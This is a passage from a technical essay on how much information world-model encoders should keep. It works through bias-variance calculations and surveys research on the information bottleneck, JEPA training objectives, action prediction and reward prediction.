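The full encoder isn't ideal for the new task either. An encoder that kept only features 1 and 3 would have an error of 0.20 at ten labels, but nobody knew in advance that the new task would need those two. Keeping every feature protects against that uncertainty, but it is worthwhile only if new tasks are common enough. If a fraction p of future tasks resemble the new one and the rest resemble the old one, the full encoder has the lower average error only above 16/p labels. If one task in ten is new, the threshold is 160 labels.

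### Shrinking weights instead of deleting features

The main objection to this argument for discarding is that least squares is a poor way to use a large latent. Shrinking the weights towards zero can control variance without deleting anything. Ridge regression does this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With orthonormal features, the penalty multiplies every least-squares estimate by the same factor between 0 and 1.

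Let S be the sum of the squared weights on the kept features, V the variance term σ²k/n, and B the bias from the dropped features. A shrinkage factor s gives an error of B + (1 − s)²S + s²V. The best factor is s = S/(S + V), and the error is then

B + SV/(S + V).

At ten labels on the new task, the full encoder has S = 1.5 and V = 1, so its error is 0.60. The narrow encoder has B = 0.5, S = 1 and V = 0.2, so its error is 0.67. The full encoder now has the lower error, whereas previously, at the same number of labels, its error was 1.00 and the narrow encoder's was 0.70. Ten orthonormal features need at least ten labels, so in this example the narrow encoder never does better on the new task, whatever the amount of data.

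This substantially weakens the case for deleting features but doesn't eliminate it. The best shrinkage factor depends on S and σ², which are unknown and hard to estimate accurately from ten labels. The result also depends on the amount of noise. If the noise variance is 4, the narrow encoder has a lower error at ten labels than the full encoder (0.94 versus 1.09), even with ideal shrinkage. The narrow encoder also remains far ahead on the old task. If that task's squared weights also add up to 1.5, the narrow encoder's error at ten labels is 0.18 and the full encoder's is 0.60, because ridge regression shrinks the two useful features as much as the eight useless ones.

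Another method, the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, so it can do better than ridge regression when only a few features matter. This also discards features, but the lasso chooses which ones using labels from the actual task, and the next task can still start with all ten features.

Double descent is a further reason to doubt that large latents are dangerous. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new data often rises until it has just enough to fit the training labels exactly, and then falls again. In a variant of the example, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the model is trained on 20 labels. With ten features, which include every feature the task needs, least squares has an expected error of 1.11 on new observations. With 18 features the error is 18, because the labels barely determine the weights and a little noise produces huge weight estimates.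 Beyond 20 features, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly. If the model picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, the error falls to 1.80 with 40 features and 1.46 with 200.

The second descent isn't impressive here, since always predicting zero would give an error of 1.5. In large neural networks, the error can fall below its first minimum, which is why many researchers no longer treat the number of parameters as a guide to overfitting. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, acknowledge that the classical trade-off doesn't always hold but still find it useful for thinking about models. For a frozen encoder, double descent only affects the variance term. It suggests that keeping more information may add less error than the classical formula implies, but it can't help a model recover feature 3 once the encoder has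 dropped it.

### The trade-off in 169 image encoders

Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang also measured how the trade-off works out with real encoders. They studied self-supervised image encoders, which learn from unlabelled pictures, and split the error of a linear probe on the resulting latents into four parts:

error = approximation + usability + probe generalisation + encoder generalisation.

Their approximation error is the error that remains with the best possible encoder and probe of the given architectures. Usability error is the extra error from using the self-supervised training method, even with unlimited data. Probe generalisation error comes from training the probe on a limited number of labels, and encoder generalisation error from training the encoder on a limited number of images. The bias in the least-squares example is closest to their usability error, though usability error also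 includes error from information that is present in a form a linear probe can't read.

Training new encoders for every comparison would have taken far too much computation, so they estimated the parts of the error by training and testing probes on different portions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For example, a probe's error on its own training images shows how well it could do if it generalised perfectly. They applied this method to 169 encoders, covering 28 training objectives and 20 architectures. Approximation error was negligible. Usability error was the largest part until about 2019, but since then the largest has been probe generalisation error, which is a variance problem.

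The best encoder often depended on the number of labels. When the probe trained on all of ImageNet, an encoder called SwAV reached 76% accuracy and one called MSN reached 74%. With three labelled images per class, SwAV reached 37% and MSN 63%. Dubois and colleagues also listed the best encoders in five groups, such as those with a particular architecture. In every group, the best encoder with all the labels was different from the best with three per class.

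These encoders differ in many ways, so a more direct test is to change the length of the latent within one encoder. Dubois and colleagues did this without retraining, for example by using the output of a network's last block alone instead of joining the outputs of its last four. For an encoder called MUGS, cutting the latent from 1,536 numbers to 384 raised accuracy from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labels per class, but lowered it slightly, from 77.3% to 77.0%, with all the labels.

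This result partly answers the objection about shrinkage. Dubois and colleagues tuned their probes well, and dropping three quarters of the latent still helped by more than eight points. With very few labels, real tuning evidently falls well short of the ideal tuning assumed in the ridge calculation. But with full data the shorter latent did only slightly worse, so most of what the longer one added was either redundant or irrelevant to ImageNet's classes. The extra information might have mattered for another task, but the experiment gives little evidence about that, because researchers had been choosing encoders by their ImageNet scores for years.

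Bias and variance don't always trade off in practice. Training on more crops of each image mostly reduced usability error, and sometimes reduced probe generalisation error too. Vision transformers had lower probe generalisation error than the older ResNets and no worse usability error. An encoder can sometimes lower its variance by arranging information better, without discarding more of it.

### How much state an agent should distinguish

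The same calculation applies to agents that merge states. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has a fixed set of recorded experience. The agent merges states according to some abstraction h, estimates a model of the merged world by counting, and acts as if this model were correct. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward it loses compared with the best policy is at most

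2/(1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error),

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much future rewards count. The approximation error measures how much the merged states differ in their rewards and transitions, and it doesn't depend on the amount of data. The estimation error is

R_max/(1 − γ) × √( ln(2|h||A|/δ) / 2n ),

where R_max is the largest possible reward, |h| is the number of merged states, |A| is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the data cover the rarest combination of merged state and action. A finer abstraction spreads the same data over more combinations, so n falls and the estimation error rises.

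The bound describes the direction of the trade-off better than its size. With γ = 0.9, it multiplies the sum of the two errors by 200, but an agent can never lose more than 10 R_max in total. The bound therefore rules out any possible loss only when the two errors add up to less than 0.05 R_max.

Jiang and colleagues use it to choose between a coarse abstraction and a finer one that splits some of its merged states. Their method first computes the value of each action in the coarse model, then recalculates those values one step ahead with the data grouped by the finer states. If the largest change exceeds a threshold based on the finer abstraction's estimation error, the method chooses the finer abstraction. The agent therefore separates merged states only once it has enough data to show that the difference matters. Jiang and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee is within a factor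 of about 1/(1 − γ) of the bound for the better of the two abstractions.

A robot can apply this method only while it still has the finer description. Suppose it has merged red and blue boxes, and its owner then introduces a fine for opening red ones. If the colours are still in memory, the robot can split the merged state after enough fines. If a frozen encoder dropped the colours, the robot can't tell which boxes lead to a fine, and more data won't help. The test also covers only the rewards in the data, so a result in favour of merging is no evidence that the distinction will never matter.

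An agent that can't see the whole state has to decide how much of its history to keep. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) proves separate bounds on bias and overfitting for this case too. If the agent's summary of its history gives beliefs about the hidden state that differ from the correct ones by at most ε in total, the bias is at most 2εR_max/(1 − γ)³. The overfitting bound, like the one for merged states, shrinks as 1/√n and grows with the number of distinct summaries.

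They tested this on 50 small random worlds with five hidden states, five possible observations and two actions. An agent that uses only the current observation has 5 situations to distinguish. If it also uses the previous observation and action, it has 50, and with one more step of history it has 500. It must choose one of two actions in each situation, so the number of possible policies rises from 32 to 2⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰⁰. With only a few recorded trajectories, the agents with the shortest history did best. As the number of trajectories grew, the best history length increased.

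François-Lavet and colleagues then replaced the counting method with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. Overfitting fell when data were scarce, although agents given longer histories still overfitted more than those given short ones. With plenty of data, the network did as well as counting. As in the ridge result, a better learner reduced the harm from extra information but didn't eliminate it. They also found that agents with little data did better if they planned as though distant rewards mattered less than they do. Planning this way also adds some bias to reduce variance, but the agent can undo it later by changing one number.

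### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is the best-known general argument for discarding information. It trains an encoder to make

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

as small as possible, where X is the observation, Z the latent and Y the label. The encoder therefore keeps information about the label and drops the rest, and β sets how much the label is worth. The hope is that an encoder that drops more will need less data to generalise.

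*Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) gives the idea some support when the latent takes only a few values. If the encoder is fixed in advance, the number of samples needed to estimate I(Y; Z) depends mainly on the number of possible latents, and hardly at all on the number of possible observations. With ten possible latents and a million samples, the paper's bound puts the estimate within about 0.65 nats of the true value with 95% confidence. With 1,000 possible latents, the margin grows to about 61 nats, far more information than the latent could contain. A world model's latent, with hundreds of continuous numbers, has far too many possible values for the bound to be useful.

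The guarantee is weaker if the same sample also determines the encoder. The simplest version of Shamir and colleagues' bound for that case again depends on the number of possible observations.

One group conjectured in 2019 that a similar result holds for deep networks, with the gap between training and test error at most about √(2^I(X;Z) / 2n). *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains why this fails when the network learns its encoder from the training data. An encoder could memorise the training pictures and output the correct yes-or-no label for each of them and "no" for every other picture. Its latent would hold at most one bit, but it would be useless on new pictures. I(X; Z) misses this problem because the memorised information is in the encoder's parameters rather than in the latent.

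Kawaguchi and colleagues prove two bounds to replace the conjecture. If the encoder doesn't depend on the labelled data, the gap between training and test error is at most roughly

√( (I(X; Z | Y) + 1) / n ),

ignoring constants and logarithms. I(X; Z | Y) is the information the latent holds about the observation beyond what the label already tells you. This is a large improvement, because under the conjecture each extra bit in the latent doubled the number of labels needed, while here each bit adds a fixed amount. If the encoder learns from the same data, the bound needs another term inside the root, I(encoder; training data), which measures how much the encoder depends on the particular training set.

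The first bound fits the frozen encoders in world models fairly well, since their builders usually train them on separate data. But it is a weak argument for a narrow encoder because it limits only the gap between training and test error. An encoder that discards what the task needs can do equally badly on both, which leaves no gap. Which information is superfluous also depends on the label. In the earlier example with two independent bits, a latent that keeps both has one superfluous bit, B, when the task is to guess A. An encoder that followed the bottleneck closely for that task will have deleted B, so its latent cannot help if the next task is to guess B.

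The extra term for learned encoders is hard to measure. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that it is no larger than the number of bits needed to write down the network's parameters. Listing a billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 16 billion bits, so this bound is useful only if a much shorter description exists. They propose a different measure, the prequential regret, which can be computed from training alone. One trains the network on the first block of data, records its total log loss on the labels in the next block, adds that block to the training data, and repeats until all the data has been used. The prequential regret is the sum of the recorded losses minus the final network's total log loss on all the training labels.

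On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled pictures, this regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error. This is good evidence that some form of simplicity goes with generalisation. But Yang and colleagues measure how simple the trained network is, and a simple network can have a latent that keeps nearly everything, since an encoder that copies its input has a very short description.

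### Whether deep networks compress on their own

Some researchers have claimed that ordinary training discards irrelevant information without being designed to. As *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) recounts, Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that a network's layers first gain information about the label and then lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017 in networks trained on handwritten digits. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes the second phase as a shift from memorisation to abstraction. If this were a general law, the loss of information that made an encoder good at a narrow task would also gradually make it less useful for other tasks.

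The evidence is mixed. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero. Gabrié and colleagues later found that compression can occur with ReLU if the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information. *Learning is Forgetting* cites a finding by Goldfeld and colleagues that networks can generalise without compressing.

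Part of the trouble is that many studies measure mutual information by sorting each unit's activity into bins. Some activation functions level off at a maximum, so as training pushes activity towards that maximum, more values land in the same bin. The measured information then falls, even if the exact values still distinguish every input. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this by studying networks whose units have only two possible values. According to the paper, many earlier analyses are unreliable even on whether a compression phase exists, and compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation.

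*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) tries to defend the theory with a new measure of compression based on synergy, the predictive information that inputs carry jointly but not separately. ReLU networks that generalised well without compressing under the usual measure did compress under the new one. The new definition may be better, but whether a network has compressed then depends on the definition used. Designers can't assume that training on a label will remove all other information from the latent, or that it will preserve that information.

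### Compute, rollouts and limited capacity

Even if a downstream model shrinks its weights perfectly, the encoder still has to compute every feature of a larger latent, the robot has to store them, and the predictor has to predict them. A linear predictor for a latent of k numbers has k² weights, so increasing the latent from two numbers to ten increases the weights from four to 100. Under the assumptions of the first example, the total variance of a one-step prediction is k²σ²/n, so it also increases by a factor of 25.

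These errors can also spread during a rollout. If the wallpaper doesn't affect the cup, the correct weight from wallpaper to cup is zero, but a weight estimated from limited data usually won't be exactly zero. Each step then adds a little of the wallpaper error to the cup's predicted position. Shrinking the predictor's weights reduces this effect, but it doesn't help a planner that uses a fixed distance between latents, because that distance has no task-specific weights to shrink. A team could learn a better distance for each task, but that requires data from the task.

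If the latent has a hard capacity limit, keeping information for one task can mean losing information needed for another. Turner, Arumugam and colleagues study this in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Their agent starts in the middle of a 3 by 3 grid and must reach a goal that appears in one of two known places. Its encoder may keep at most R bits about the state. For each R, they calculate the encoder that lets the agent imitate the best policy as closely as possible.

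When the goals are on opposite edges, one bit is almost enough, because the agent only needs to know whether to go up or down. Below one bit, performance drops sharply. Goals in adjacent corners take more information to handle perfectly, but an agent with very little capacity does better on them than on goals on opposite edges, because some moves bring it closer to both corners. Limited capacity therefore hurts most when tasks require different actions in states the encoder can no longer tell apart.

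Limited agents concentrated on the closer goal, especially if it also appeared more often, but when the two goals were equally attractive, they hedged by moving towards each half the time. Turner and colleagues also prove that the reward lost is at most √D(R) / (√2 (1 − γ)²), where D(R) is the smallest average divergence from the best policy that R bits allow. This bound is also loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent can't lose more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only when D(R) is below 0.02 nats. Their encoder is given both goals and how often each appears, so even the hedging agent is prepared only for those two.

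More tasks can also make a general encoder the simpler choice. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, treat every variable as a string of bits, each written as +1 or −1. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term when the function is written as a polynomial. They assume that training favors solutions with the lowest total degree. For a single task, a direct solution is then always at least as simple as one that first recovers the variables behind the data and computes the answer from them, so training doesn't favor learning variables that the task doesn't use.

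A network trained on many tasks has to recover the variables only once and can then reuse them. If there are d underlying bits, the shared solution is certain to be simpler when the total reduction in the tasks' degrees exceeds d². With ten bits and a reduction of three degrees per task, 34 tasks are enough. Real networks follow the assumed preference only approximately, and Zhang and colleagues find that whether a network recovers the true variables is sensitive to its architecture. But their result is a reason to expect narrow training to produce narrow encoders, even when the latent has plenty of room and the training objective doesn't require the encoder to discard anything.

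## What each training objective keeps and discards

An encoder trained on few tasks tends to keep little, so it matters what each kind of training rewards an encoder for keeping. For example, a camera might watch a robot arm move a cup. The recordings come from many homes, so the wallpaper differs between recordings but never changes during one. A small warning light on the wall is randomly on or off in each frame. The robot earns a reward when the cup is on a shelf.

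| Objective | What it rewards keeping | Wallpaper | Cup position | Random light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Whatever explains the most pixel variance | Yes, early | Yes | Only with room to spare |
| Latent prediction with a safeguard against collapse | Whatever is predictable | Yes | Yes, unless other features crowd it out | No |
| Contrastive learning on successive frames | Whatever the two frames share and other frames lack | Yes | Yes, unless other features crowd it out | No |
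| Action prediction | Whatever reveals the action | No | Only if the arm's own movement isn't enough | No |
| Reward prediction | Whatever affects the reward | No | Yes | No |

An actual encoder can keep more than its objective rewards, because the objective may not penalise the extra information.

### Reconstruction and pixel variance

Reconstruction usually minimises the squared error summed over all pixels. If a variable shifts the values of n pixels up or down by δ, dropping it adds about nδ² to the error. Suppose the warning light covers 16 pixels and changes each by 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Dropping it adds 4 to the error. Dropping a faint change in the room's lighting that shifts 40,000 pixels by 0.05 adds 100. Keeping the lighting therefore reduces the error 25 times as much as keeping the warning light, even if the warning light signals a fire.

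When the encoder and decoder are linear, the best latent with K numbers for reconstruction keeps the K directions in which the images vary most. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether recognising objects requires the same directions. They trained a classifier on small photographs filtered to keep only some of the directions. It reached 45% accuracy with the high-variance directions, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the low-variance directions, which explained 20%. For pictures without a background, the directions useful for reconstruction and classification were much the same, but backgrounds, finer classes and higher resolution each reduced the overlap.

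An autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained by reconstruction) also learns the high-variance directions first and the others exponentially more slowly. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten classes and added a classification loss to one of each pair. The two could reach the same reconstruction error but differ in classification accuracy, from about 50% to almost 90%. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latent has what a task needs in a usable form.

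These tests all involve recognising objects, and a task about lighting would probably reverse the result. Balestriero and LeCun also find that an autoencoder with enough capacity eventually learns both kinds of feature, which is the main reason to use reconstruction for unanticipated tasks. Reconstruction may give too much weight to unhelpful details, but keeping one more visible detail always lowers its error, which isn't true of the other objectives in the table.

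Changing the reconstruction task can change which features an encoder keeps. Masked autoencoders hide patches of the image and learn to fill them in from the rest. In the linear case, Balestriero and LeCun prove that masking can bring the learned features closer to those that classification needs, while adding Gaussian noise to the images makes no difference. With noise of variance σ², keeping a direction of variance v reduces the reconstruction error by v²/(v + σ²), which still increases with v, so the order of the directions stays the same. The best mask varies between datasets, and on one set of handwritten digits nearly all masks made the features worse for classification, so it is hard to choose a mask without knowing the task.

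### Latent prediction and predictability

Under latent prediction, the number of pixels a variable affects no longer matters directly. What matters is how well the model can predict it. Write the light as B = +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, with both equally common, and suppose it stays the same from one frame to the next with probability p. The correlation between successive frames is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

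The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is (2p − 1) times the current value, and its error is

1 − (2p − 1)².

If p is 0.5, the error is 1.0, the same as for a model with no information about the light. The error falls to 0.36 when p is 0.9 and to zero when p is 1. It is also 0.36 when p is 0.1, because a light that usually switches is as predictable as one that usually doesn't.

Now suppose that a safeguard against collapse requires every number in the latent to have a variance of 1. Using a number to record the random light adds 1.0 to the prediction error, while using it to record a feature of the wallpaper adds nothing. Training therefore favours the wallpaper, assuming that the light affects nothing else in the latent. If the robot stops whenever the light is on, recording the light reduces the error in predicting the robot's movements, which favours keeping it.

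Which variables an encoder keeps also depends on how far ahead the model predicts. Over k frames, the correlation falls to (2p − 1)^k. A light with p = 0.99 has an error of only 0.04 one frame ahead, but 0.98 a hundred frames ahead. Predicting over longer intervals can therefore lead an encoder to drop variables that it would keep when predicting only the next frame.

LeWorldModel, the small system introduced earlier, shows how these incentives arise in a real algorithm. Each training step goes as follows:

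1. The encoder turns each frame in a batch of short recordings into a latent.
2. The predictor takes up to a few of these latents, with the actions that followed them, and predicts the next latent. During training it receives the true earlier latents instead of its own predictions.
3. The algorithm adds the squared prediction error to SIGReg, the bell-curve penalty, which has a weight of 0.1.
4. It adjusts the encoder and predictor together to reduce this total.

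Maes and colleagues let the prediction error adjust the encoder through both the current latent and the next one. Training can therefore lower the error by improving the prediction or by making the target easier to predict, for example by removing the random light from the latent.

SIGReg limits how far this can go. If the latents follow a standard bell curve along every direction, then by the Cramér-Wold theorem they follow a round, multidimensional bell curve, which an encoder with constant output can't produce. But well-spread latents can still lack information that a task needs. *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* (2026) makes the same point, and *AVL-JEPA* (2026) extends it to most other safeguards against collapse.

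Some JEPAs instead guard against collapse by computing the target latent with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the prediction error doesn't adjust directly. Complete collapse would still minimize the loss, but training rarely reaches it. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced SIGReg, compares designing such safeguards to a game of "Whac-A-Mole".

### Slow features and spare dimensions

An encoder can discard the light even when its latent has 192 numbers and the state of a task like PushT takes only about seven, because it can fill the spare numbers with further functions of variables it already keeps. Suppose a variable A follows a standard bell curve and has a correlation of 0.95 between frames. Then (A² − 1)/√2 also has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with A. Its correlation between frames is 0.95², or about 0.90, which gives a prediction error of 0.19. The random light would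 give an error of 1.0, so training favours (A² − 1)/√2 over the light, even though it adds no information beyond A.

Variables that stay constant during a recording are even better for this purpose, because every function of them is also constant and therefore perfectly predictable. Wallpaper, for example, could supply any number of such features. It has to differ between recordings, though, because a feature that never varies across the data can't satisfy the variance requirement.

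VICReg, a common safeguard, constrains only the variances of the latent's numbers and the correlations between them, so it wouldn't penalise a latent containing A and (A² − 1)/√2, even though both depend only on A. SIGReg is stricter and would penalise this pair, because its points lie on a parabola instead of in a round cloud. But SIGReg is one term in a weighted sum, so a lower prediction error can outweigh a small SIGReg penalty. The encoder can also fill the latent with other predictable details. Extra dimensions therefore don't guarantee that the latent keeps an unpredictable variable.

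In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested several training objectives on images of three dots, one stationary and another moved by the agent's actions. Latent-prediction encoders with a VICReg or contrastive loss kept only the stationary dot, although their latents had 512 numbers. An encoder trained to predict actions kept the dot the agent controlled and ignored the stationary one, while an encoder trained by reconstruction kept both.

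Sobal and colleagues suggest that latent prediction favours slow features. The idea that slowly changing features are the important ones is older, and its best-known form is slow feature analysis, which *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (2020) traces to a 2002 paper by Wiskott and Sejnowski. Slow feature analysis extracts uncorrelated features that change as little as possible over time, on the assumption that the underlying causes of a signal change more slowly than the signal.

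Latent prediction can keep features that change quickly but predictably, such as a light that switches in every frame, whereas slow feature analysis would drop them. The controlled dot should also have been predictable, since the predictor receives the agent's actions. It was probably lost because features of the stationary dot had already filled the latent without any prediction error, leaving little pressure to encode the controlled dot. Later tests in small environments examine how far this problem extends.

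### Agreement between views

In contrastive learning, the matching inputs are often two views of the same thing. A typical loss is

−ln( exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ),

where s₊ is the similarity between the latents of the matching views, the sum covers all N candidates including the correct one, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. If the latent is constant, the encoder can only guess, and the loss is ln N.

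Keeping a fair yes-or-no variable that always agrees between the views rules out half the wrong candidates, which can lower the loss by up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The maximum reduction falls to 0.37 nats if the views agree 90% of the time, and to zero if they agree half the time. When the views are successive frames, this is the same as the light example, with agreement in place of predictability. When they are two copies of a photograph with altered colours, keeping the exact colours does little to lower the loss.

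Contrastive learning has its own version of the crowding problem. Suppose there are 256 candidates and the latent already holds 20 independent bits that the two views share. The chance that at least one wrong candidate matches on all 20 is about 0.02%, so adding a bit about the cup barely lowers the loss. If the wrong candidates come from other homes, the wallpaper might supply those 20 bits. If they come from the same recording, the wallpaper doesn't distinguish them, and the encoder has to use something that changes. The choice of wrong candidates can therefore matter as much as the choice of views.

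### Theory comparing pixels with latents

*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) derives exact solutions for simple versions of reconstruction and joint embedding, which compares latents instead of pixels. Both methods need views that vary the features irrelevant to the task, and more data can't make up for views that don't. Supervised learning doesn't need such views, because it can learn which features are irrelevant from enough labels. Joint embedding needs a weaker match between the variation and the irrelevant features than reconstruction, so it is preferable when those features are large. In the robot example, this would favour joint embedding if the wallpaper takes up most of the frame and the views differ in their wallpaper, though the designer must already know that the wallpaper is irrelevant.

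*How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) examines the course of training in deep linear networks trained by self-distillation, in which an encoder learns to predict the output of another copy of itself. Even in a simplified setting where self-distillation and reconstruction learn similar representations, self-distillation favours features with large regression coefficients. A feature's regression coefficient is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Suppose two features both have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the target. If noise raises one feature's variance to 4, its coefficient falls from 1 to 0.25, so training favours the cleaner feature. This gives a reason to expect JEPAs to avoid noise even when their capacity isn't limited, though it is less certain whether the result carries over to large nonlinear encoders.

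*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects latent prediction to the bias-variance trade-off. It shows that a JEPA objective amounts to taking a large table of how often each observation follows another under a given action, and approximating it with a table whose rank is limited by the size of the latent. A larger latent can capture weaker regularities but needs more data to estimate them. For the ±1 light, the strength of the regularity in a suitably normalised table is |2p − 1|, so a completely random light contributes nothing at any latent size.

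### Action prediction and its limits

An encoder trained by latent prediction can discard differences that the agent caused. Suppose a robot can push a cup left or right, and the encoder gives both resulting frames the same latent. The predictor can predict this latent perfectly whichever way the robot pushes, but a planner can't use it to choose a direction.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that action prediction penalises this merger. Take two actions, a₁ and a₂, that occur from the same state with probabilities q and 1 − q and lead to different frames. If the encoder gives both frames the same latent, the mean squared error of any model that infers the action from the latents before and after it is at least

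q(1 − q) ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / d,

where d is the number of components in an action. If left is −1, right is +1 and they are equally common, the bound is 1/4 × 4 = 1. A model that ignored the latents and always guessed 0 would have the same error. For these two transitions, the forward prediction error can meanwhile be exactly zero.

The result applies only when the encoder merges the two outcomes completely. If the camera can see the arm, the arm's movement may reveal the action, in which case the encoder can drop the cup without increasing the action-prediction loss. It can also drop the wallpaper, or a parked car that the robot will later need to avoid.

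Shi and colleagues add action prediction to LeWorldModel by training a small network to predict each action from the concatenated latents before and after it. They tested the method on the same recorded movements rendered with either one visual appearance or many. On PushT, adding action prediction raised planning success from 72.2% to 87.5% with one appearance and from 9.1% to 77.2% with 24. On TwoRoom with 36 appearances, it raised success from 53.2% to 97.3%.

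Each recording kept a single appearance throughout, so appearance was a stable, predictable feature of the kind latent prediction favours. The gains depended on using the action loss to train the encoder and on pairing the actions correctly, which supports the proposed mechanism. However, the starting points and goals in the main tests came from the training recordings, and the current frame and goal image always shared an appearance. These tests show that action prediction helps a model ignore irrelevant variation, but they provide little evidence about tasks that need something the agent doesn't control. *CF-JEPA* (2026) also adds action prediction to LeWorldModel to make it more robust.

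Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, argue that the action network shouldn't see both latents separately. It might infer the action from clues in a single frame, such as the arm's posture, without the latent properly representing the change between frames. Their network sees only the difference,

Δz = latent after the action − latent before it,

and the full loss is the latent prediction error plus a weighted action prediction error. There is no SIGReg term. If the encoder collapses to a constant, Δz is always zero and the action is unrecoverable, so the action term alone discourages total collapse. The version they tested recovers five successive actions from the difference across five steps.

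Delta-JEPA had the highest average success on all four tasks tested. It reached 79.3% on a task where an arm moves a cube, compared with 64.1% for LeWorldModel, and 89.1% on PushT, compared with 84.5%. Since neither of its loss terms directly rewards recording the block in PushT, its encoder probably keeps more than its objective requires. Relying on this extra information for an unanticipated task would be risky. Without SIGReg, the objective does even less to make the encoder keep anything the agent doesn't affect.

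The evidence conflicts on whether using the difference between latents works better than using separate latents. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference worked consistently better. Shi and colleagues found the reverse on PushT with 24 appearances, where separate latents gave 77.2% and differences 65.8%, although the difference version varied widely between training runs. The two methods did equally well on TwoRoom. Shi and colleagues kept SIGReg and predicted actions from adjacent latents, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

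### Reward prediction and other auxiliary tasks

An encoder trained only to predict reward keeps the variables that change the reward. Adding latent prediction forces it to also keep whatever determines later rewards. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this for any auxiliary function of the observation, whether the reward or another function the designer chooses.

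Two observations are equivalent here if the auxiliary function gives them the same value now and after every possible sequence of actions. This is a form of bisimulation, with the auxiliary function in place of the reward. Under a theorem for deterministic environments, if the encoder and predictor reach zero error on both latent prediction and the auxiliary task, observations that aren't equivalent must have different latents. If they shared a latent, the model would make the same predictions for both, and after some sequence of actions at least one prediction would be wrong.

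Yu and colleagues tested this on images of zero to eight objects, where each action adds or removes one object. The reward is 1 for one count and 0 for the rest. If the rewarded count is four, images of three and five objects both have a reward of 0, but adding an object brings the reward to 1 only for the image with three. The same reasoning separates all nine counts, even though the reward has only two values.

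The trained encoder produced nine clusters. Training on reward alone separated the counts into only three rough groups, and latent prediction alone collapsed completely. A decoder trained alongside the combined model, without influencing its encoder, couldn't recover the objects' shape, colour or position from the latents.

The encoder lost shape and colour even though both stayed fixed during an episode and were therefore perfectly predictable. Yu and colleagues did not use a safeguard that forces every number in the latent to vary, so the encoder gained nothing by keeping a stable but irrelevant feature. The light calculation, which would suggest keeping both features, assumed that safeguard. Prediction error penalises only what is hard to predict, so what the encoder keeps depends on the other terms in the loss.

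When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward with 256 random weighted sums of the image, the decoder recovered the objects' positions and some of their colour and shape, but the latents were no longer organised by the number of objects. An auxiliary task that preserves almost every difference between images can leave the information in a form that is harder to use.

The theorem assumes perfect training, and it doesn't require equivalent observations to merge. The clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, and the plots show them at their tightest. The experiment also redrew the positions at random after every action, so it doesn't strictly meet the theorem's assumption of determinism. Even so, the theorem gives designers a useful guarantee about the differences their auxiliary task depends on. But a count-based auxiliary task doesn't guarantee that the encoder will keep colour,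 which the robot would need if someone later asked it to sort the objects by colour.

### Should world models learn from pixels?

Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPAs in 2022, has argued for years against training world models to predict pixels. Majumdar (2026), in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, restates the case, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Many details of future frames, such as the movement of leaves, are unpredictable.
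2. A model trained to predict pixels has to spend capacity on these details anyway.
3. Planning doesn't need them.
4. A model that predicts latents can drop them and concentrate on what it can predict.

Few would dispute the first premise. Balestriero and LeCun's work partly supports the second premise, since pixel losses do prioritize large features. But a model can also respond to unpredictable detail by predicting its average, after which more capacity won't reduce the error.

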